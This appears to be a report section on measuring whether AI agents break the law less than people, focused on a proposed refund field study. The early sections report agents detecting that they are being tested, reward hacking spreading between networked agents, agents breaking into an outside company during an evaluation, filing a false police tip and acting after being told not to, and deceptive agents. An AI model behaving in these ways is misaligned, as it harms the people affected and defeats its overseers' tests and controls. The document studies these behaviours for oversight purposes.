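A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human participants and 50% for guessing. Both the model and the humans did better when the transcript showed an agent using tools. A simulated office in which every conversation leads towards an offence may be easy to recognise as a test.

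If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results could be biased in either direction. A model that has learned that testers reward caution would look more law-abiding than it is, while one that treats the customer as fictional might mislead her more readily and look less law-abiding than it is. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by placing the purchasing assistant in a casual workplace chat. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses the related problem that a model may have seen the test questions during training. Its software writes a new scenario for each run, with new databases and files. It also checks every step the agent took, because an agent can skip a required consent check and still produce an answer that looks lawful.

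### Choosing the tasks

Testers choose tasks in which breaking the law is tempting, because they would learn little from the others. Most real tasks offer no such temptation, so a headline figure that an agent breaks the law half the time can't be applied to its daily work. Suppose, for illustration, that one real task in 200 is tempting and that agents break the law in 40% of those. They would then break it in 0.2% of all tasks. But agents do a great many tasks, and at that rate they would commit 20,000 violations in every ten million.

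The share of tempting tasks will also change. Tesla drivers learned within weeks how to satisfy Autopilot's reminders, and employees could learn just as quickly that the word "urgent" gets an order through. Staff may also give the agent the jobs they would rather not do themselves, as the delegation experiments suggest. Either habit would raise the violation rate in ordinary use even if the model didn't change.

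### Agents in groups

Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time, whereas companies increasingly run many together. "Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms" (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating on it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept doing so on new tasks.

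Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall rate in such a network depends heavily on how many agents are exposed:

overall rate = 0.44 × share with a cheating neighbour + 0.02 × share without

About 6% of agents cheat when a tenth of them have a cheating neighbour, and 23% cheat when half do, although the models are the same. A company that tested its agents one by one would expect about 2% to cheat. Cheating on an assigned task usually breaks no law, and an agent that copies a shortcut might still refuse to copy a fraud, so these figures aren't rates of illegal conduct. Illegal conduct could well spread by the same mechanism, however, since Okamoto and colleagues found that agents complied less after learning that another company had escaped an audit.

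In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) let agents run small businesses in a simulated economy. Many went bankrupt, and losses changed which tools the agents chose, in some cases towards harmful options such as dark-web dealings. The study covers about 53,000 decisions but only 58 runs. Decisions within a run affect one another, so they provide weaker evidence than 53,000 independent decisions would.

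### Violations in ordinary use

Reports of real violations by agents became common in 2026. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. These cases show that agents break rules outside simulations, but we can't calculate a violation rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. A company that looks for violations and publishes them will also seem worse than one that does neither.

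Cross also reports a survey by Salt Security, a software company, in which nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected that an AI agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year. The figure is a share of respondents, so like the survey of soldiers that Arkin cited, it can't show how often violations occur. It also combines confirmed cases with suspicions, and an unauthorised action may be legal.

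Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that British government testers counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during cybersecurity tests that touched real outside systems. Stokel-Walker adds in the *Scientific American* article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that some of the agents behaved deceptively. The testers could calculate a rate per run, but it would describe agents with permission to hack, which have far more opportunity to break into something than an agent that books travel.

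Court records are unlikely to provide better figures soon. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that the law is unclear about who is liable in such cases. Until that is settled, an agent can do something that would be a crime for a person without anyone recording an offence.

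## How to test whether AI agents break the law less than people

A test of whether AI agents in ordinary use break the law less often than people has to give both the same work and check it in the same way. Refund requests would be a good place to start, because there are many of them and the law on refunds is fairly clear. Suppose a British online retailer is considering moving refund requests from its customer service staff to an agent.

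The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a retailer is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does. In either case, the retailer could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA suggests testing an agent before fielding it, for example with an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar users. It also wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly. A field study could combine the two methods by comparing the agent with staff on similar customers and having a reviewer check both sets of exchanges.

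### Trials that come close

Companies have already run experiments of this kind, though not to measure legality. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers by employee ID. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised an AI agent that answered routine chats and handled all other chats themselves, while the other 345 handled all chats themselves. Chats in the group with the AI agent became 3.2% shorter overall, with no significant change in customers' ratings or in how often customers had to get in touch again. On routine chats alone, ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

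Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. People made the hiring decisions in both groups, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also half as likely to report gender discrimination, according to Chicago Booth, Jabarian's business school. Of the results in these trials, reports of discrimination come closest to measuring a breach of law, but they are still a proxy, because applicants can't see how an interviewer treats others, and some may assume that a machine doesn't discriminate.

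*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human callers at persuading people to repay debts. Each month, a Chinese lender took a random 10% of newly overdue loans above a minimum size. AI callers handled half of these for the first few days before people took over, and people handled the other half throughout. A company could run a permanent legal audit in the same way.

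### Defining a breach

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing the question in a fixed form that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For the retailer, the question could be "Among customers who ask for a refund that the law entitles them to, how many does the retailer refuse each month?"

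Most of the answers come from two statutes. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, people who buy goods online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, they usually have 30 days to reject faulty goods for a refund. The retailer may promise a longer returns period in its terms, so the researchers have to decide in advance whether breaking that promise counts as a violation.

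The researchers should also count refunds paid to customers who had no right to them. These payments don't break consumer law, but an agent that paid every request would never wrongly refuse one. Without this count, the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent was applying the rules or just approving too many refunds.

Two consumer lawyers could judge each case from written instructions, with a third to settle disagreements. The researchers should publish the definition of a breach, the instructions and the planned calculations before the study starts, so that they can't later pick the definition that gives the result they want. Jabarian and Henkel posted an analysis plan in a public registry for the trial reported in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025).

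The test should compare the agent with the staff who handle refunds now, working to their usual targets. If managers press staff to keep refunds down, the agent should get the instructions those managers would give it. An agent told only to be fair might do better than staff who would have behaved just as well under the same instruction.

O'Keefe and colleagues report doubts that ordinary staff are the right legal standard, since AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Under one proposal they describe, an AI's conduct would be unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the same conduct does across all actors, human and AI. Once agents did most of the work, that rule would compare each agent mainly with other agents.

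### Assigning the requests

A computer can randomly assign each incoming request to the agent or a member of staff. The analysis should count each request under its original assignment, even if a person later takes it over from the agent. Otherwise the agent would get credit for the easy requests, while its failures would count against the staff.

In the Alibaba trial, people took over more than 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent started. The chats it finished alone were 65% shorter than similar ones that people handled, but across all the routine chats in the trial, including those that people took over, the reduction was only 17%. If agents also hand over the legally difficult requests, counting only the requests they finish would exaggerate their compliance in the same way.

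Handing over a request can also cause new problems. When Alibaba's software called in a worker because a customer had become frustrated, the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to get in touch again than in similar chats that people had handled throughout. The workers wrote fewer messages in these chats and made less effort to find a solution. If a worker wrongly refused a refund after a handover, the breach should count against the agent's group even though the worker broke the rule, because the retailer would be fielding the agent and the handover together.

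The two groups also must not read each other's records. In experiments by Vaid, agents copied a teammate's cheat from a shared record. An agent that looks up past refund decisions could similarly copy a staff member's unlawful refusal, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Marking the refusal as wrong might not prevent this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

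Starting each request in a new session would help keep earlier decisions from influencing later ones. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. But if the retailer's agents will share a memory in ordinary use, the study has to let them share it too. The researchers should then randomise whole groups of connected agents, because agents in the same group don't make independent decisions.

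Some work is hard to divide request by request. A company with 40 purchasing offices could instead introduce agents in ten offices each quarter, in random order, and compare them with the offices still waiting. This is a difference-in-differences study with randomized start dates. The number of offices limits the strength of the evidence, even if each office makes many purchases.

### Recording the work

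The retailer should log every request, including those that the agent declined, a person overrode or the customer abandoned. Customers who give up after a misleading answer never receive a formal refusal, so a list of completed refunds would leave them out. The log should also record every step of each request, as the test by Zhao and colleagues does.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, lists details that a report on a security incident involving an agent might need, such as the agent's memory, the tools it used and how much freedom it had to act. A refund study needs much the same details. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund because it read an out-of-date policy from its memory, the retailer has to correct the memory, and changing the model might not fix the problem.

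Automatic alerts are a poor substitute for reading the cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Auditors should therefore read a random sample of cases from the full log, without waiting for an alert or a complaint.

The auditors should also not know whether a person or an AI agent handled each case. Removing names won't be enough if the agent writes in a recognisable style, so an assistant could first summarise every case in a standard format. The researchers can check whether this worked by asking the auditors to guess who handled each case. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the audit wasn't fully blind.

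### How many requests the study needs

Suppose first that the retailer already knows its staff wrongly refuse 1 request in 1,000, and wants evidence that the agent does better. If the agent's true rate is p, the chance that it handles n requests without a breach is:

chance of no breaches = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. If auditors find no breaches in n requests, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate the highest likely rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. The agent would have to handle about 3,000 requests without a breach to show that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 299 clean tests as the equivalent figure for a rate of 1 in 100.

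The calculation assumes the auditors would have noticed every breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the auditors catch only 30% of breaches, the retailer needs 10,000 clean requests instead of 3,000.

A single breach also raises the requirement. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, but 77 with one. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the numbers are:

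| Breaches found | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

Requiring zero breaches would also fail many agents that break the law less often than staff do. An agent that wrongly refuses 1 request in 2,000, half the staff's rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a breach.

In practice the retailer probably doesn't know the staff's rate and has to measure both. The number of requests needed in each group is then roughly:

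n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To distinguish a breach rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, the study needs about 47,000 requests in each group. Those requests would include only about 47 breaches by staff and 24 by the agent.

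The agent in the 17-day Alibaba trial started too few chats for this test, since at these rates it would have committed about six breaches. An earlier Alibaba trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), covered about 2.56 million chats by 5,940 workers in four weeks, so a large company could reach the required sample size quickly. A smaller company could study a rule that people break more often. If staff broke it once in 100 requests and the agent once in 200, about 4,700 requests in each group would be enough.

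### When detection differs

As the toner experiments suggest, auditors may find it easier to spot an agent's breaches than a person's. A member of staff may settle a request in an unrecorded phone call. Suppose that the agent really does break the law half as often:

| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| True breaches per 1,000 requests | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of breaches detected | 30% | 90% |
| Recorded breaches per 1,000 requests | 0.30 | 0.45 |

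The agent appears to break the law 50% more often than the staff, although it actually does so half as often. With these true rates, the ranking reverses whenever auditors are more than twice as likely to detect the agent's breaches as the staff's. A larger study would measure the rates of detected breaches more precisely, but it wouldn't correct for the difference in detection.

Recording staff calls and auditing both groups from the same kind of summary would narrow the gap. The researchers can estimate the rest by planting cases with a known right answer. For example, they could send in test customers who are clearly entitled to a refund and check how many wrongful refusals the auditors catch. Dividing each group's recorded rate by its detection rate then gives the true rate (0.30 ÷ 0.3 = 1.0 for the staff, and 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5 for the agent).

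Using another AI model as the auditor would be much cheaper, but it would introduce errors of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for them by having people check a sample of the same cases. The correction uses the AI judge's sensitivity, the share of real breaches it flags, and its specificity, the share of lawful decisions it correctly passes:

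true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction works badly when breaches are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags about 11 requests in every 1,000, only one of which is a breach. If the researchers estimated the specificity from their sample as 98.9%, the corrected rate would fall below zero, and if they estimated it as 99.1%, the rate would be about 2 in 1,000.

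The judge may also be better at assessing one group than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. One AI judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Using a single correction for both models could make the better one look like the worse one, with apparently high confidence. A refund study would therefore need separate human-checked samples for staff and for the agent. An AI judge would be more useful for choosing which cases lawyers read first, provided they also read a random sample of the rest.

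### Copies that make the same mistake

The sample sizes above assume that each breach is independent of the others. Copies of one model don't satisfy this assumption, since an agent that misreads the rule on sale items will misread it every time. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of the same small model got the same quiz questions wrong. The correlation between their errors was about 0.7. They convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

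effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × correlation]

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.7, the effective number is 1.4. Adding more copies hardly changes it.

The same formula applies to groups of similar requests. Suppose the retailer's requests fall into groups of 100, such as cancelled orders for sale items, and the correlation between breaches within a group is 0.05. Each group provides as much information as about 17 independent requests, so 47,000 requests provide as much as about 7,900. If the staff's errors cluster to the same degree, the study needs about 280,000 requests for the agent and the same number for the staff, instead of 47,000 each. Staff errors may cluster less, because 50 employees are unlikely to misread a rule in the same way unless they all had the same training.

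Correlation makes the number of breaches less predictable without increasing the expected number. It also makes it unclear whether a failure that recurs across many uses of a model is one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. The retailer should report both the number of customers wrongly refused and the number of separate faults behind those refusals, because one misread clause can hurt a hundred customers but may need only one correction.

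If every retailer used the same model, they might all wrongly refuse the same customer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan discuss this worry about decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that relying on one algorithm makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere. A study at one retailer can't settle the matter. Using several different models might not remove the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. An AI judge might also share the agent's mistakes, which is another reason not to treat its verdicts as final.

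### Following the system over time

The Alibaba trial ended after 17 days, and the company gave the agent to all workers the next day. This left no comparison group to show whether the results lasted. In the British speed-limiter trials, drivers overrode the system more as they got used to it, which suggests that the retailer should run its test for at least a year. Over that time, customers may learn which phrases get a refund approved, and supervisors may stop checking. A year would also include the returns that follow Christmas.

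After the study, the retailer could keep sending a random 5% of requests to staff. It would then notice if the agent's advantage disappeared.

The model will probably change during the year. The Chinese lender upgraded its AI caller five times. Each time, it ran the old and new versions side by side on randomly assigned cases, so Choi and colleagues could measure the upgrade's effect. One upgrade raised the amount collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points. Human callers then collected 3 points less on the sixth day because the loans that reached them were harder to collect, but anyone looking only at their results would have thought they had got worse.

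### Counting the total

If the agent breaks the law half as often as the staff but handles ten times as many requests, it commits five times as many breaches. Randomly assigning incoming requests to the agent or the staff can't reveal this, because the study includes only requests that have already arrived.

To measure the agent's effect on total breaches, the retailer would have to introduce it in some randomly chosen regions, then compare the number of requests and the breach rate with those in the other regions. An agent that answers at midnight may receive requests from customers who would otherwise have given up. Most of them would get money they were owed, so total breaches could rise even though consumers gained a lot overall.

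The main threats to the study, and the steps that deal with them, are:

| Threat | How it could mislead | Design step |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | The agent gets easier requests, much as Autopilot gets easier roads | Assign requests at random and keep each in its original group |
| Volume | A lower breach rate hides a larger number of breaches | Compare totals between regions with and without the agent |
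| Policy change | The retailer changes its returns policy or the model during the study | Run both groups over the same dates, and run old and new models side by side |
| Displacement | Wrongful refusals fall but late payments or misleading answers rise, as speeding did among truckers with electronic logs | Choose other legal duties in advance and audit those too |
| Fading | An early improvement disappears | Follow both groups for a year, then keep sending some requests to staff |
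| Unequal detection | The group with better records looks worse | Audit blind, and plant cases with known answers |
| Correlated errors | One repeated mistake looks like many independent ones, or a clean run like proof | Allow for clustering in the sample size, and count separate faults |

### Objections to field testing

Refund deadlines are unusually precise, but much of the law requires people to act reasonably, and lawyers may disagree about whether someone did. If the lawyers don't know who handled a case, their disagreements shouldn't favour either group, but they make a real difference harder to detect. The researchers should report how often the lawyers disagreed, and whether the result changes when they leave out the disputed cases. If the result does change, the study hasn't shown which group complies more. An agent that does well on refund deadlines may still do badly on vaguer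 duties, so the retailer would have to study those separately.

Auditing all 94,000 requests would take about 31,000 hours if two lawyers each spent ten minutes on every request. The retailer can avoid most of this work by testing only the rule against wrongly refusing refunds. A customer who received a full refund wasn't wrongly refused one, so the lawyers need to read only the requests that didn't end in a full refund. If those are a tenth of the total, the audit takes about 3,100 hours. This shortcut doesn't work for misleading statements, which could occur in any exchange.

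Random assignment exposes some customers, without asking them, to whichever group turns out to comply less. But a retailer that moves every request to an agent at once takes the same risk with all its customers, and never finds out whether the change helped. Randomising is easiest to defend when nobody knows which group complies better and the retailer compensates everyone the auditors find it wrongly refused. The researchers should set a breach rate at which they would stop the study early. Leaving out vulnerable customers would protect them during the study, but the retailer would learn nothing about how its agent treats them.

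The CMA says a business should tell customers they are dealing with an AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Some customers may then behave differently. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers were less likely to keep a promise to repay when they had made it to an AI, so shoppers might also be more willing to lie to one about a broken kettle. The retailer would have to give the same notice in ordinary use, so any resulting change in customers' behaviour is part of the effect of fielding the agent.

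The company's control of the data is the hardest objection to answer. One of the five researchers on the Alibaba trial works for the company, and the lender in the debt study is unnamed, so outsiders can't easily repeat either analysis. A retailer would also create evidence of its own breaches. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that organisations are unsure what liability they take on by recording and sharing such information. Registering the study would make it harder to hide a bad result. It would also help if outside auditors drew the sample from the full log and the regulator agreed in advance how to treat breaches that the retailer found and corrected.

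Public incident reports don't depend on a company's cooperation in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a reporting system would reduce the gap between what companies and governments know. But existing reporting duties are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents. California's law, for example, covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so it would not require a report of a wrongly refused refund.

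Reports also can't supply a breach rate, because the exposure and the detection rate are usually unknown. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some entries described many cases at once, so the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Drug regulators have long had the same difficulty, and their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Reports are more useful for deciding what to study. If customers keep complaining that an agent denies refunds on sale items, auditors know to include enough of those requests in their sample.
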